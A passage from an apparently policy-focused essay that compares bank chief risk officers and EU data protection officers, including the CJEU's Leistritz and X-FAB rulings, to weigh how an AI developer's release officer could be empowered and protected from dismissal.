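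That second explanation is a warning for AI developers. The release officer depends on what engineers find, and engineers may look less hard for problems if they assume the officer will catch any serious one.

### How the three results can all be true

Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk staff were, while Pernell and colleagues looked at whether the bank had appointed a chief risk officer. A bank can appoint one but give her little authority. Suppose 50 banks have no chief risk officer and hold $10bn of risky derivatives each. Another 50 have one, of which 15 have a strong officer and hold $5bn each, and 35 have a weak officer and hold $15bn each. Banks with an officer then hold $12bn on average, more than banks without one, even though banks with a strong officer hold the least.

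The figures are invented, but they show that the findings need not conflict. The findings also concern different outcomes. A bank may hold many derivatives and still lose less in a crisis if some of them protect it against falling prices.

None of this proves that strong risk officers made banks safer. A cautious board may hire a strong risk officer and also tell its lending staff to avoid dubious mortgages. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer did nothing. Conversely, a bank may appoint a risk officer because it plans to trade more derivatives, which would make such officers look more harmful than they are.

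Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem. According to their working paper's summary, they allowed for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives, and compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as a conservative tradition. They also tried to allow for the effect of past risk on a bank's later risk controls. But a new chief executive who strengthens the risk department and cuts risky lending in the same year could still produce the pattern they found.

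A fairer comparison would use banks that had no choice about having a chief risk officer. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* reports that, after the financial crisis, American law required listed banks with at least $50bn in assets to designate one. Banks just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be fairly similar. However, requiring a bank to have a risk officer doesn't guarantee that the officer will be a strong one.

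The studies give modest support to having an AI developer's release officer report to the board, and less to simply creating the post. The losses they measure fall largely on the bank and its shareholders, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the developer.

### What EU law gives a data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities and some companies, such as those that monitor people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The organisation may choose an employee or a contractor. It doesn't have to hold a competition for the post, but the person must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. The GDPR doesn't require a degree, so its standard is more flexible than the one for a Qualified Person in medicines, but this also makes it easier to appoint someone underqualified.

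The data protection officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Her employer must give her the resources she needs and involve her in good time in anything that concerns personal data. It may not instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. The ban on penalties helps protect her against punishments subtler than dismissal, such as the missed raises at Boeing. She may have other duties, provided they don't create a conflict of interests.

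The protection still depends on proving why the employer acted. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Belgian case in which an officer argued that he was dismissed because of his data protection work, while his employer blamed professional shortcomings. He claimed three months' salary for the loss of a protected post and 17 weeks' salary for unreasonable dismissal. Three months of the salary OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness would be about $139,000, less than 5% of the $3m that the officer in the first section's example lost with her job.

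### The rulings in Leistritz and X-FAB

German law protects data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does. An employer that is required to have an officer can end her employment only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with her data protection work. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its officer with ordinary notice in 2018 because it was restructuring and planned to outsource the work. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether EU law allowed the stricter German rule.

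In *Leistritz* (2022), the CJEU held that a country may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as this does not undermine the GDPR's aims. Wiggin explains that a country may not, for example, force a company to keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or doesn't do the job properly. Such protection could help where the GDPR's own rule might not, because a company that reorganises a department can claim that it isn't punishing anyone.

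The other case concerned an employee of X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker, who was both its data protection officer and the chair of its works council, which represents staff. The company removed him as data protection officer because it thought the two roles conflicted. The CJEU ruled in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that a conflict exists if an officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, and that national courts must judge this case by case. German judges later found the two posts incompatible, according to Buse's *Works council chairperson as the data protection officer*.

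Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes?* lists chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of people who might have such a conflict. The test would be easy to adapt to AI by barring anyone who decides which models to build, or how to train them, from also judging whether they are safe to release. This rule is clearer than a general demand for independence, and it would let the officer do research that has no bearing on the models she reviews.

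### Power and protection side by side

| | Chief risk officer | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Sets limits and challenges decisions, and can veto loans at some banks | Advises and monitors |
| Expertise | The necessary skills, which a regulator checks in the UK | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice |
| Reporting line | To the board or its risk committee | To the highest level of management, which may not instruct her on her tasks |
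| Other duties | No revenue-earning business and normally no second senior job | Allowed if they create no conflict of interests |
| Dismissal | For any reason the board accepts, subject to national law | Not for doing her job and, in Germany, only for a serious reason |

If a data protection officer tells a company that its plan is illegal, the company can still go ahead. She has some influence, because her written advice may embarrass the company if a regulator investigates, and she can contact the regulator herself. But her formal power is much the same as that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, though she is far better protected.

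Suppose ten releases ought to be stopped. A well-protected adviser objects to all ten, and the company's leaders listen to her four times. An officer with a veto but little protection recognises all ten dangers but dares to block only five of the releases. The officer stops one more release than the adviser, but would stop fewer than she does if the leaders were a little more willing to listen or the officer a little more afraid. An officer with both the veto and the protection would stop all ten.

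A release officer with a veto could also do more damage than an adviser if her judgement were poor, because a company can ignore an adviser who objects to everything but must obey a veto. This may be one reason lawmakers have found it easier to protect people who only give advice. One way to reduce this risk, suggested by the limit in Leistritz, is to let the company dismiss a release officer for incompetence but not for an unwelcome decision. Someone other than the chief executive would have to judge the grounds for dismissal, because a chief executive whose launch has just been blocked could mistake a correct refusal for incompetence.
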